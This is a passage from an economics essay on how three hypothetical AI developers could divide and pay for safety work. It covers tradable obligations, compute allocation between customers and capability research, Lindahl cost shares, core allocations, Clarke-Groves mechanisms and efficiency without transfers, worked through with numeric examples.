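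Under tradable obligations, the regulator sets the total amount of safety work instead of its price. Suppose it requires 5.83 units from each developer but lets developers pay one another to do the work. The price settles at 10 per unit, and each developer does its own work until the next unit would cost it more than 10.

| Developer | Required | Does itself | Buys or sells | Cost without trade | Cost with trade |
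|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5.83 | 10 | sells 4.17 | 17.0 | 8.3 |
| Medium | 5.83 | 5 | buys 0.83 | 34.0 | 33.3 |
| Small | 5.83 | 2.5 | buys 3.33 | 68.1 | 45.8 |

All three save money, and the work ends up where it is cheapest. Because a trade moves work from one developer to another without changing the total, the developers' own benefits no longer distort the result. If the regulator had divided the 17.5 units quite differently at the start, that would have changed who paid but not who did the work.

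The price of 10 assumes that no developer can influence it. Here Large is the only seller and could hold out for a higher price. Pollution markets have many traders, but only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, so such pricing power may be a serious problem in practice.

Existing proposals for AI mostly put a price or a limit on computing. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable allowances for computation to save energy and help smaller companies compete. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap the production of robots and computing hardware and auction permits. Both schemes are practical because regulators can count chips. But the permits would go to the companies that expect to earn most from computing, which may not be the ones that can use it most safely.

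A tax has the same difficulty. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, observe that a tax on data centres' electricity would encourage companies to use less electricity, while one on reserved capacity would encourage steadier use. Because companies respond to what is taxed, a tax on compute would reduce the risk from AI only as far as that risk depends on compute, and it would not reward a developer for making the same model safer. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes.

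Bornstein and Bedi mention a scheme that comes closer to pricing safety itself. A developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems during a set period. This could work for fairly common accidents that investigators can trace to a model. It would do little about rare disasters, because a dangerous model would usually get through the period without causing one, and its developer would get the deposit back.

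### Measuring the risk removed

Applying the rule requires a common unit for comparing risk reductions at different developers, such as the chance of catastrophe per month. If three developers each run a 1 percent risk per month for about a year and a half, their combined risk is roughly 40 percent.

The AI Futures Project suggests that the government set a maximum level of risk for each company's operations, with outside assessors who have the access of an employee estimating that risk. A company could choose its cheapest way of staying below the limit, such as using a less efficient but safer design. If every company had the same limit, their marginal costs would still differ unless they could trade risk allowances. The AI Futures Project accepts that such assessments are subjective and that companies would press the assessors for favourable ones.

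*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, is more pessimistic. It accepts that an accurate limit on risk would lead companies to choose efficient measures, but considers such a limit implausible. The writer expects companies to run perhaps a 10 or 20 percent annual risk of AI takeover, which regulators would find intolerable if they believed it. An official finding that a company was within the limit would therefore probably be wrong.

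The post also argues that when pressure for safety comes from regulators, staff or the public, a company looks for the cheapest way to satisfy them, which may have little to do with the cheapest way to reduce risk. A price would make this worse if officials could not measure the work properly, since a developer could earn money by exaggerating its results.

Counting the compute that goes into safety research is easier, but safety and capability work overlap, so someone still has to decide what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project proposes making developers publish the results. A company that used its safety allocation to build stronger models would then pay for all the computing itself but share the findings with its rivals. But a company might keep its best code out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant to its real models.

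The rule can still work well when cost estimates are moderately wrong. Suppose a planner believed that Small's costs climbed twice as steeply as Large's, when they really climb four times as steeply. The planner would assign 8.75 units to Large and 4.375 to each of the others, for a total cost of 95.7 instead of 87.5. That is 9 percent too much, but still well below the 119.1 for an equal split. Rough estimates could therefore improve on an equal split, provided that they measured real reductions in risk. For many safeguards, it is doubtful that they would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on the long-term effectiveness of the measures that several leading developers have adopted voluntarily.

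For now, the rule is most useful where developers can run the same test, such as checking how many of a fixed set of dangerous requests get through their filters. Elsewhere, it can suggest which developers should do more of the work, but it can't reliably set how much each should do.

### Customers or capability research

The comparison is somewhat easier inside a single developer, because the same safety research can draw its compute from different places. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two sources. A developer can serve its customers less or do less capability research, the work that makes its models more powerful. The lower-cost source is the one where customers lose less for each unit of risk removed.

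Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, derived the result directly for an AI developer, so it doesn't rely on an analogy with pollution. But the model, in a paper revised in November 2026, has only one developer and represents its rivals as a fixed deadline, so it cannot show how Large, Medium and Small should divide the work. It also measures cost in lost services rather than money, so it doesn't settle who pays.

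The numbers come from a scenario that begins when AI can fully automate coding. At full speed, the developer needs another 18 months to build AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work. It uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, and there is a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI along the way. A regulator wants to lower this risk, but customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no stage of capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

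Taking the extra safety compute from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each more powerful model, but the developer also spends longer running models that are already dangerous. In Gan's baseline, the extra preparation matters more, so compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more risk than the same amount taken from customers.

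Slower research also harms customers, because better models reach them later. They may also have to wait longer for more compute. Once the 18-month programme is complete, the developer no longer needs capability research, and the compute this frees could serve customers. Which source takes less from customers depends on how much of the freed compute they can use. The table gives the services lost per unit of risk removed, calculated from Gan's figures in the paper's own units.

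| Source of safety compute | Customers can use all the freed compute | Customers can use none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Capability research | 16.1 | 9.0 |

The two sources, customers and capability research, cost the same when customers end up with 63.5 percent of all compute after the programme, which Gan calls the funding threshold. Capability research is the lower-cost source if customers will get less than that, and customers are the lower-cost source if they will get more, because delay then costs them a lot.

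Taking a constant share of compute from customers raises the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Doing the safety work early cuts the probability to 51.0 percent for the same loss of services, because early findings protect against all the later dangers and customers lose less at the start, when the developer has fewer chips and weaker models. Under this plan, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and is back at 5 percent halfway to the final level of capability. Allowing the regulator to cut capability research as well lowers the risk by less than another percentage point.

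That last result depends on the small service budget. As customers give up more compute, each further unit becomes more valuable to them. If the regulator lets them lose more than about 30 percent of their services, taking any further safety compute from capability research sacrifices less value than taking it from customers, even if customers could later use everything that research frees.

The starting estimates are much less certain than these decimals suggest. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain and gave the numbers only "for sake of example". In the same example, the risk was about 40 percent if regulators limited it through regular assessments while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to calculate how productive safety research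 is. Gan also assumes that safety learning would continue at half its original rate without any dedicated compute, and that the danger ends with the programme. The fall from 75 to 51 percent follows from these assumptions, and Gan does not present it as a forecast.

The funding threshold is less sensitive to the assumptions than the risk figures are. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the early safety plan reduces it to 13.8 percent, and the threshold stays the same. If the danger continues after the programme, the threshold rises to at most 66.2 percent.

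But other plausible changes reverse the answer. Gan values services by the square root of their quantity, so a customer with four times the compute gets twice the value. If the value of extra compute fell off faster, with a fourth root, taking compute from capability research would sacrifice less value than taking it from customers, however much compute customers could use later. If it fell off more slowly, with a power of three quarters, taking compute from customers would sacrifice less value in both columns of the table. Nobody knows which curve is right, though Gan notes that short-run estimates of demand for AI models suggest the value of extra compute falls off quickly.

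The answer also depends on how much of its compute a developer already uses for capability research. Above 64 percent, a small cut causes so little delay that capability research is the cheaper source, however much compute customers could use. Gan cites a registration statement that Anthropic filed with the American securities regulator in October 2026, which reported that at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of the year went to something other than paying customers. If all of that went to capability research, capability research would be the cheaper source. But the figure includes free users, the company's own use of its models and some safety work, so the share for capability research could be below 64 percent.

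The overlap between safety and capability research also matters here. Gan tested how much worse a regulator would do by fixing the compute shares before knowing how safety research works. At the baseline budget, uncertainty about how productive safety research is, or how well its findings carry over to stronger models, added at most 0.15 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. Uncertainty about whether safety research also speeds up capability added as much as 5.9 points. If safety research does speed up capability, moving compute to it from capability research delays the developer less, so a regulator who knew this could have required more safety work within the same limits.

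## Who should pay for the work

The equal-marginal-cost rule determines how much work each developer does, but not who pays. At the joint optimum, the work costs Large 50, Medium 25 and Small 12.5. If each pays for its own work, their payoffs are 55, 27.5 and 5. Small would refuse this arrangement because it gets 7.625 when each developer acts alone, even though the three together would gain 30.4 from it.

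Large and Medium can get Small to take part by paying some of its costs, much as the travel agencies in Tsoy's model can pay the provider for extra safety training. A payment between developers, or transfer, doesn't change how much work each one does, so the three still remove 17.5 units of risk at a total cost of 87.5.

Economists say that an arrangement meets the participation constraints if nobody does worse under it than by staying out. Large would gain 105 from the joint optimum but could get 28.5 by going alone, so it would pay at most 76.5. Medium would pay at most 31.5 and Small at most 9.875. Together they would pay up to 117.9 for work that costs 87.5, so many ways of splitting the cost leave all three better off.

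### Paying in proportion to benefit

The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed in 1919 that people should share the cost of a public good so that they all want the same amount of it. In *The ratio equilibrium and a voting game in a public goods economy*, Kaneko (1977) gave the idea the form used here. Each participant pays a fixed percentage of the total cost, however large that cost is. The percentages form a ratio equilibrium if everyone, thinking only of their own interest, would then choose the same total.

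Each unit of risk reduction is worth 6 to Large, 3 to Medium and 1 to Small, so their cost shares are 60, 30 and 10 percent. Large owes 52.5 and spends 50 on its own work, so it pays Small 2.5. Medium owes 26.25 and spends 25, so it pays Small 1.25. Small spends 12.5 and gets 3.75 back from the other two. Their payoffs are 52.5, 26.25 and 8.75, and all three do better than they would alone.

They also agree on the total. Once they have removed 17.5 units of risk, removing a little more would cost 10 per unit. Large would pay 6 of that and gain 6, Medium would pay 3 and gain 3, and Small would pay 1 and gain 1, so none of them wants to do more or less. In general, the cheapest way to remove A units costs A²/3.5, and the marginal cost is A/1.75. A developer with benefit b and cost share s wants the work to continue until s·A/1.75 = b, which gives

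A = 1.75·b/s.

When cost shares are proportional to benefits, b/s is the same for everyone. If the three paid equal shares instead, Large would want 31.5 units, Medium 15.75 and Small 5.25.

When marginal cost rises, splitting the actual cost by percentage works better than charging each developer a personal price for each unit, which is how textbooks often describe Lindahl's idea. If the developers paid 6, 3 and 1 for every unit, they would pay 175 in all, twice what the work costs, and would still have to decide who kept the difference.

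*Existence, Uniqueness and Some Comparative Statics for Ratio- and Lindahl Equilibria* (Buchholz, Cornes and Peters, 2006) proves that under standard assumptions there is exactly one ratio equilibrium, and that it is Pareto efficient. *Axiomatization of ratio equilibria in public good economies* (van den Nouweland, Tijs and Wooders, 2002) shows that it is the only method with three properties, one of which is consistency. Suppose Small accepts its 10 percent and leaves the meeting. Consistency means that if Large and Medium then renegotiate how to cover the other 90 percent, they will again agree on 17.5 units and shares of 60 and 30 percent, so Small doesn't need to stay to protect its interests. These results concern public goods in general, and they apply to AI developers only to the extent that safety is a public good.

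An agency could also create the same incentives by redistributing money after the work is done. Caplan, Cornes and Silva (2001), in *How Effective and Efficient Can the Kyoto Protocol Be in Controlling Global Carbon Dioxide Emissions?*, model two regions that choose and trade emissions cuts, knowing that an international agency will later redistribute income between them. Because the agency spreads the gains and losses, each region in effect faces its Lindahl price and makes the efficient cuts. This requires the agency to know how much each region values the outcome, and both regions to expect to gain from taking part.

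Benefit shares are less clearly fair. *Justifying the Lindahl Solution as an Outcome of Fair Cooperation* derives them from the principles that people should make equal sacrifices and that nobody should envy anyone else. But Anich and Van Essen (2025), in *Just Lindahl Taxation*, point out that one can easily construct cases where the result offends our sense of justice. They propose giving each person a schedule of prices instead of a single price.

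Benefit shares become awkward once the public is a participant, because the likely victims of accidents would be paying developers to stop endangering them. If each unit of safety work is worth 90 to the public, the public would pay 90 percent of the 8,750 that the social optimum costs. Everyone would still gain, since each developer's payoff would be ten times as high as under the developers' own agreement and the public would come out 7,875 ahead.

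Llavador and Roemer (2019), in *Global Unanimity Agreement on the Carbon Budget*, avoid this problem by starting from a different set of rights. Under their proposal, firms pay into a global fund for all the carbon they emit. Each country's share of the fund is proportional to the harm that further emissions would do to it, which makes all countries want the same global limit. In the paper's simulation, Africa receives a net $193 billion a year and the United States pays a net $99 billion. Llavador and Roemer defend the shares because they are efficient and countries would agree on them, not because they are just. They doubt that anyone can define a just climate agreement without first deciding how to distribute the world's resources in general.

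### Equal shares, ability to pay and risk created

Climate negotiators have considered many other principles. *Who Should Pay for the Response?*, from the United Nations panel on climate science (IPCC), lists thirteen, each with a rule for applying it. The table compares three alternatives with the two arrangements above. For ability to pay, it uses made-up shares of the developers' combined revenue, with 80 percent for Large, 15 for Medium and 5 for Small. For risk created, it uses made-up shares of the risk they cause, with 50, 30 and 20 percent respectively.

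| Way of splitting the bill | Large pays | Medium pays | Small pays | Payoffs (Large, Medium, Small) | Who would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays for its own work | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 55, 27.5, 5 | Small |
| Benefit | 52.5 | 26.25 | 8.75 | 52.5, 26.25, 8.75 | No one |
| Equal shares | 29.17 | 29.17 | 29.17 | 75.83, 23.33, −11.67 | Small |
| Ability to pay | 70 | 13.13 | 4.38 | 35, 39.38, 13.13 | No one |
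| Risk created | 43.75 | 26.25 | 17.5 | 61.25, 26.25, 0 | Small |

Equal shares treat every member of the industry alike. An organiser needs to know only the total bill and who the members are, although it may be hard to decide which of the many firms that adapt AI models should count as members. Under equal shares, Small would pay 29.17 for safety that is worth 17.5 to it, and would be 11.67 worse off than if nobody did any safety work.

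Under the ability-to-pay principle, a fair burden is proportional to a developer's means, regardless of who caused the risk or benefits from reducing it. In the IPCC's version, each country's costs are the same percentage of its national income. For developers, the nearest equivalent to national income is probably revenue, which auditors already check. But a voluntary agreement can't charge a developer more than it is willing to pay. If Large had 90 percent of the revenue, it would owe 78.75, slightly above its limit of 76.5.

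Charging by risk created follows the "polluter pays" principle. With the numbers in the table, Small would pay exactly what it gains, so it would refuse. A supporter of the principle could reply that Small's refusal shouldn't count. Participation constraints use the go-alone outcome as their baseline, which implies that others must pay a developer to give up its freedom to impose risks on them. Another principle on the IPCC's list favours Small, because it holds that nobody should end up worse off and that any losers should be compensated. Whichever principle is right, a voluntary agreement needs Small's consent, but a government can require it to pay.

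Finding out who created the risk is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives intimate imagery made without the subject's consent as one example of harm, where the victims suffer psychologically and socially. The image may not show which developer's model produced it. A regulator would have to use forecasts to divide the blame for a catastrophe that has not happened.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) applies a form of this principle to AI developers. A Pigouvian fee charges people for the harm they do to others. Under the proposal, an intermediary would arrange deals in which developers share data and computing power, and would charge a fee for each deal. Together, the fees would equal the cost of the extra catastrophe risk from faster progress. The paper argues that developers would pay because direct deals are expensive to negotiate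 and verify, and because the intermediary could exclude developers that cheat from later deals. But this assumes that sharing is worth much more to them than the fee. The fee also covers only the risk that the deals add, not the risk that developers already create. Setting the fee would also require putting a price on a catastrophe.

It is unclear how much fairness affects whether an agreement succeeds. The IPCC reports that some researchers expect countries to cooperate more willingly on terms they consider equitable. Victor studied earlier environmental agreements and concluded that fairness mattered little and willingness to pay mattered more. If his conclusion also holds for AI developers, a voluntary agreement depends more on meeting the participation constraints than on finding the fairest principle.

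### Shares that no group would gain by leaving

Benefit shares satisfy all three developers in the running example, but they wouldn't in every case. Suppose each unit were worth 9 to Large and 0.5 to each of the others. Large would do 9 units even without an agreement. Medium and Small would each get more than 4.6 by going alone, but only 4.375 by paying 5 percent of the joint-optimum bill, so both would rather leave the work to Large. *Lindahl Equilibrium*, a set of university lecture notes, explains that Lindahl's method ensures only that nobody is worse off than if they contributed nothing and had no public good.

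*The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities* (Chander and Tulkens, 1997) solves this by having each developer pay what it would have spent without an agreement, then splitting the extra cost in proportion to benefit. With the original numbers, the extra cost is 87.5 − 20.375 = 67.125. Large pays 18 plus 60 percent of this, or about 58.3, while Medium pays 22.4 and Small pays 6.8. Their payoffs are 46.7, 30.1 and 10.7. Large gets less than under simple benefit shares because it receives no credit for work it would have done anyway.

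Under these shares, no developer or group of developers would gain by leaving. Economists say that such an outcome is in the "core". Even if every developer does better than it would alone, a group may still gain by leaving. If Large paid 46.5, Medium 31.3 and Small 9.7, for example, Large would do much better than it would alone, and Medium and Small would do slightly better, with a combined payoff of 29. But those two could get 30 by leaving together and doing 2 units and 1 unit of work, while Large went back to 6. Under Chander and Tulkens's shares they get 40.8, so they stay.

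The method treats the go-alone outcome as a fair starting point, so it is open to the same objection as the participation constraints. It also needs an estimate of what each developer would have spent without the agreement. Nobody can observe this once the agreement is in force, and a developer could lower its bill by claiming that it had planned to spend very little.

Chander and Tulkens proved their result for countries that share pollution, so it applies to AI developers by analogy, although the running example has the linear benefits and rising costs of their simplest case. They assume that if anyone leaves, the rest stop cooperating too. If Large and Medium instead kept cooperating after Small left, they would do 13.5 units between them, and Small would get 13.6 for almost no effort, more than the 10.7 it gets by staying.

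Some economists whom Chander and Tulkens cite assume that the others do stay together when one member leaves. They conclude that only small groups will last, because leaving becomes more tempting as the group grows. Even so, none of our three developers would gain by leaving alone if Large paid no more than 69, Medium no more than 24 and Small no more than 3.9, and those amounts would together cover the bill. In a larger industry, the limits might add up to less than the bill.

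### Misreporting the benefit

These calculations assume that everyone knows what safety is worth to each developer. An organiser would probably have to ask the developers, and if the bill is split according to benefit, a developer can reduce its share by reporting a lower value.

Suppose Large says that each unit is worth 4 to it instead of 6, while the others tell the truth. The agreed total falls from 17.5 to 14 units, but Large's share of the cost falls from 60 to 50 percent and its payoff rises from 52.5 to 56. Small's payoff falls to 7, less than it would get by going alone.

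The other two can lie as well. If each developer chooses its best report given what the others report, Medium and Small both claim that safety is worth nothing to them. Large then has nobody to share the cost with, so it gains nothing by lying and pays the full 31.5 for 10.5 units of safety. This is more than the 7.75 units they would produce if each worked alone, because the work is still done where it is cheapest, but it is 40 percent less than the joint optimum.

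Equal shares don't solve the problem. Large would exaggerate its benefit to raise the total, and Small would understate its own to lower it. Spiegel's *Clarke-Groves mechanisms for optimal provision of public goods* shows that when two people split the cost equally, each has a reason to misreport unless they value the good equally.

Around 1970, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves independently found a way to make honest reporting each participant's best choice. Each participant reports its benefit, and the organiser uses the reports to choose the total. The organiser then charges each participant the full cost of the work minus the benefits that the others report. Large's charge is 87.5 − 70 = 17.5. Large gains 105 from the work, so its payoff is 87.5, which equals the combined payoff of all three. Large therefore does best by making the combined payoff as high as possible, which it does by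 reporting honestly, whatever the others report. The same is true of Medium and Small.

However, the charges do not usually add up to the cost of the work. The same formula gives Medium a charge of −35 and Small a charge of −70, so the organiser has to pay them 105 in total. It must also pay 87.5 for the work but collects only 17.5 from Large, which leaves it 175 short.

Clarke's own version avoids this deficit. The organiser fixes the cost shares in advance, and each developer pays an extra charge equal to the loss its report causes the others by changing the total. With equal shares, Medium and Small alone would choose a total of 10.5 units. Large's report raises the total to 17.5, which leaves them 9.3 worse off, so Large pays a charge of 9.3. Small pays 7.1 for lowering the total, and Medium, whose report makes little difference, pays 0.1.

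The organiser now has 16.6 more than it needs. It generally can't return the money to the developers, because someone who expects to receive the revenue may have a reason to misreport (Sinn, 1986). Sinn also warns that the charge ignores what a person can afford and could bankrupt them. Small, which was already losing 11.67 under equal shares, would now lose 18.8. Nobody would pay an extra charge if the organiser had fixed the shares at 60, 30 and 10 percent, but it would have needed to know the benefits before asking.

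Green and Laffont (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that only mechanisms of the Clarke-Groves kind always choose the efficient total and make honest reporting each participant's best choice whatever the others report. In general, the charges under these mechanisms do not add up to the cost of the work. The running example is an exception, because with three developers and quadratic costs an organiser can make the charges add up to exactly 87.5. One such set of charges is 36.75 for Large, 18.38 for Medium and 32.38 for Small, which is nearly twice what Small gains. A fixed payment from the other two could keep Small in the arrangement, but the organiser would need a rough idea of everyone's benefits to set the amount.

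Economists have also designed procedures that lead to Lindahl's shares in a Nash equilibrium. These procedures are easier for the organiser but harder for the participants, because a developer's best report depends on what it expects the others to report. Even an honest AI developer would struggle to give a figure, since nobody has measured how much a developer loses when a rival's model causes an accident. Developers might therefore settle for shares based on something auditors can check, such as revenue, and negotiate the total separately.

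## What is efficient when developers cannot pay each other

So far, Small has joined an agreement willingly only when Large and Medium could pay part of its costs. But Large may refuse to fund a competitor, and developers in rival countries may not trust any institution to hold the money. Without these payments, each developer pays for exactly the work it does, so the division of work also determines how the costs are shared. The equal-marginal-cost rule still gives the division with the lowest total cost, but other divisions can now be efficient too.

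Suppose a rich town and a poor town share a polluted lake. Removing one more tonne of waste would cost the rich town $10 and the poor town $8. If the rich town can pay the poor town $9 to do it, each gains $1, so it would be wasteful for the rich town to do the work itself. If no payment is possible, moving the work to the poor town saves the rich town $10 but costs the poor town $8. Both arrangements are then Pareto efficient, because switching from either one to the other would leave one town worse off.

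### The condition for efficiency

In *Who Should Abate Carbon Emissions?*, Chichilnisky and Heal (1994) worked out the general condition for countries that cut their carbon emissions. Their model, reprinted in *Environmental Markets* (Chichilnisky and Heal 2000), allows any number of countries. Each country's welfare depends on its own consumption and on the quality of the atmosphere, which is the same for all. Cutting emissions uses up output that a country could have consumed, and no country can send goods or money to another.

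Maximising a weighted sum of all countries' welfare, with weight w_i on country i, produces one efficient outcome for each set of weights. Using every possible set of weights produces all the efficient outcomes.

Now suppose country i does one more unit of abatement. It gives up an amount of consumption equal to its marginal cost, MC_i. If another dollar of consumption would add v_i to its welfare, the weighted loss is w_i·v_i·MC_i. The gain is the weighted value of a cleaner atmosphere to all the countries together. Call this K. It is the same whichever country does the work, because they all share one atmosphere. At an efficient outcome the loss equals the gain, so

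w_i·v_i·MC_i = K for every country i.

Marginal costs must therefore be equal in weighted welfare, but they need not be equal in money. If two countries have the same weight and a dollar adds half as much welfare in the richer one, the richer one should keep contributing until its last unit costs twice as many dollars as the poorer one's.

Chichilnisky and Heal illustrate this with two countries in which abatement grows with the square root of spending. Suppose both countries are equally good at abatement and their people care equally about consumption and the atmosphere. A country with four times the consumption should then spend four times as much on abatement. That buys twice as much abatement, and the last unit of abatement costs twice as much.

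Allowing transfers adds a second condition, that w_i·v_i be the same in every country. Otherwise the planner could raise the weighted total by moving money to a country where it is higher. Once w_i·v_i is equal everywhere, it drops out of the comparison and marginal costs must be equal. The transfers have to be lump-sum, meaning that their size does not depend on what the recipient does. Chichilnisky and Heal call the conditions for equal marginal costs "quite restrictive", because they require either such transfers or a decision to ignore distribution.

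### What the welfare weights do

Economists had commonly treated unequal marginal costs as proof of waste. Sheeran's 2006 note, *Who Should Abate Carbon Emissions?*, revisits the dispute to explain the intuition, the critical assumption and the role of the welfare function. Chichilnisky and Hammond (2016), in *The Kyoto Protocol and Beyond*, trace the 1994 result to the assumption that each country consumes only its own output. This assumption rules out gifts between countries and stops a country from selling its unused emission permits.

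Pareto efficiency alone doesn't require a rich country to work to a higher marginal cost than a poor one. A planner could give rich countries larger weights that exactly offset the lower value of a dollar there. Equal marginal costs would then be efficient without transfers, although poor countries would do badly. Concluding that rich countries should do more requires a further judgement, such as that everyone's welfare counts equally. Chichilnisky and Heal state that they assume welfare is comparable across countries. They find the opposite judgement, that a dollar counts the same everywhere, "most unattractive" when incomes are so unequal.

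Likewise, if each of the three developers pays for its own work at the joint optimum, the outcome is Pareto efficient even without transfers. But Small would refuse it.

### Carbon prices with and without transfers

Marginal costs could differ very widely between countries. *Optimal Global Dynamic Carbon Abatement* (Anthoff, 2011) extended the theory to emissions that build up over time and applied it to a computer model of 16 world regions. In the central case, a dollar counts half as much to a person who consumes twice as much, so a region's efficient marginal cost is proportional to its consumption per person.

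With transfers, every region in 2005 should have cut emissions until cutting the last tonne of carbon cost $23. Without transfers, that marginal cost should have been $179 in Japan, $12 in China and less than $2 in sub-Saharan Africa. These figures change as countries grow, and China's should be only 15 percent below the uniform cost by 2050 and above it by 2100.

World emissions in 2050 were about 19 percent below their expected level with or without transfers. Without transfers, richer regions made expensive cuts while the former Soviet Union passed up many cheap ones, because its own people would have had to pay for them.

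Anthoff's only defence of these welfare weights is that most climate economists use them, and the paper does not address whether any region would sign such an agreement. The model also covers only two extremes, unlimited transfers and no transfers.

### Should efficiency and distribution be separate?

Many economists would object that this approach mixes efficiency with distribution. In the tradition of Kaldor and Hicks, a policy is efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, and other policies can deal with distribution. On this view, unequal marginal costs are a wasteful way of helping the poor. Without transfers, Japan would spend $179 to avoid a tonne of carbon that sub-Saharan Africa could avoid for a few dollars. If Japan paid sub-Saharan Africa $20 to do it instead, both would gain.

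Anthoff answers that the separation works within one country, because a government that can tax pollution can also adjust the income tax to compensate those who lose. No government can do this for the world. Chichilnisky and Hammond call the Kaldor-Hicks test flawed because it approves policies even if the losers are never compensated.

The economist Leslie Shiell pointed out that a permit market can provide the missing transfer. If the organiser gives a poor country more permits than it needs, that country can sell the surplus, and no government has to pay it directly. Anthoff doubts that rich countries would agree to this, since free permits had failed to win over opponents of climate policy in the United States even when the people compensated were Americans. But Anthoff accepts that unequal marginal costs might be just as hard to agree on.

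The objection is right that payments are better wherever they are possible, because the same work then costs less and everyone can share the savings. Developers in one country share a government that can tax one firm and subsidise another, so there is a good case for dividing the work by cost and deciding separately who pays. The case is weaker for developers in rival countries, which have no shared government.

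### From countries to companies

Chichilnisky and Heal proved their result for countries. Their main reason for expecting unequal marginal costs is that another $100 matters more to a poor family than to a rich one. This reason mostly doesn't apply to companies. A company doesn't have needs like a family's, and the owners of a small company may be richer than the pensioners whose funds hold shares in a large one. Size alone is therefore no reason to treat a dollar as worth less to Large than to Small.

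Unequal access to capital may be a reason for developers to stop spending on safety at different marginal costs. Suppose Small cannot borrow, and each dollar it spends on safety is taken from a product that would have returned $1.50. If Large and Medium can borrow and all three have equal weights, Small should stop when its last unit of safety costs 6.67 in cash, while the other two continue to 10. A loan or grant from Large would remove this reason for the difference. The $1.50 may also overstate the loss to the industry, since some of the product's earnings might have come from rivals' customers. A large developer that has borrowed heavily to build data centres could be shorter of cash than a small one, so a regulator would have to look at the companies' finances and not just their size.

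Companies can also refuse to take part. This makes the weights unequal even if everyone agrees that a dollar is worth the same to each developer, because the need to keep Small in the agreement enters the formula as extra weight on Small's payoff.

### The three developers without transfers

Suppose Large, Medium and Small cannot pay each other, and they choose the efforts that maximise their combined payoff while leaving none of them worse off than it would be acting alone.

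| Developer | Effort | Marginal cost | Cost of its effort | Payoff | Payoff alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10.15 | 10.15 | 51.46 | 53.13 | 28.5 |
| Medium | 5.07 | 10.15 | 25.73 | 26.57 | 21 |
| Small | 2.21 | 8.86 | 9.81 | 7.625 | 7.625 |
| Total | 17.43 | | 87.00 | 87.32 | 57.125 |

Small does 11 percent less than at the joint optimum, and the other two do 1.5 percent more. Large and Medium each have a weight of 1, and Small has a weight of about 1.145. Each developer's marginal cost multiplied by its weight is 10.15, as the condition requires.

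The figure of 1.145 is the net cost to Large and Medium of giving Small a benefit of 1. One more unit of work by Large would cost 10.145, and Large and Medium would together gain 9 from it. Since they can't pay Small in money, they compensate it with extra safety work, which costs them more than Small gains.

Moving a tenth of a unit of work from Large to Small would save Large 1.01 and cost Small 0.91. If the developers could pay each other, Large could cover Small's cost and keep the difference. Without that payment, Small would be worse off than it would be alone, so it would leave.

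The developers therefore do depart from equal marginal cost, but in this example that lowers their combined payoff only from 87.5 to 87.32, a loss of 0.6 percent of what they gain by cooperating. The loss is small because Small gets only 2.625 less at the joint optimum than it would get alone, and near that point a slight change in who does the work has almost no effect on the combined payoff.

Exempting Small completely would be much worse. If Small went back to its go-alone effort of 0.25 while Large did 10 units and Medium did 5, the combined payoff would fall to 77.4. Medium would get 20.75, less than it would get alone, so it would refuse.

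The loss grows when one developer receives most of the benefit. In the earlier variation, each unit is worth 9 to Large and 0.5 to each of the others. If each paid for its own work at the joint optimum, Medium and Small would both lose money. Under the best agreement without transfers, Large works to a marginal cost of 12.1, Medium to 3.4 and Small to 4.7. The combined payoff is 70.9, compared with 87.5 if they could pay each other and 53.2 if each decided alone, so without payments they miss almost half of the possible gain.

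In this variation, Medium stops at a lower marginal cost than Small, although Medium is larger. The developer that would otherwise refuse should be excused from some of the work, and it need not be the smallest or the one with the highest costs. In the climate model from Sheeran's article on side payments, two countries benefit equally, but one can abate more cheaply. If marginal costs were equalized, that country would do most of the work. Once its costs are less than about 1/2.8 of the other country's, it would be better off with no treaty.

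The developers' ability to refuse an agreement matters far more when the public's benefit is counted. If each unit is worth another 90 to the public, the social optimum is 175 units. But if nobody can pay the developers and none will accept less than it would get by deciding alone, the most they would agree to is about 27.5 units. At that level, all three would be exactly as well off as if each had decided alone, and the public would receive the whole gain from the agreement.

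### Tradable safety obligations

Once developers can buy and sell safety obligations, money moves between them, and marginal costs should be equal again. The starting allocation then serves as a transfer, because a developer with a small obligation can earn money by doing more safety work than it has to.

For countries, the starting allocation can also determine whether the outcome is efficient. In a chapter written with David Starrett, Chichilnisky and Heal prove that, under certain technical conditions, almost every way of dividing a fixed total of emission permits leads to an inefficient outcome. Trade still equalises marginal costs, so the countries reach that total as cheaply as possible, but the total itself may be wrong. Richer people will usually give up more for a better atmosphere, so an allocation that changes who is rich also changes how much abatement is worth paying for. In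 one of the chapter's examples, cutting the total number of permits and shifting some from a rich North to a poor South makes both better off.

The chapter notes that this difficulty does not arise for parties who value an extra dollar the same however many they have. Companies that simply maximise profit fit this description, as do the three developers in the running example. The three together value a unit of risk reduction at 10 no matter who holds the money, so 17.5 units is their joint optimum under any starting allocation. The exception would not hold if Small were short of cash, because an obligation to buy would use up money it needed elsewhere.

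The starting allocation still determines who would join voluntarily. Under equal obligations, Small would refuse even with trade, because it would pay more than it gained. At a price of 10 per unit, Small would accept an obligation of at most 2.24 units, Medium at most 5.65 and Large at most 12.65. These limits add up to 20.5, so the organiser can divide the 17.5 units in more than one way that all three would accept.

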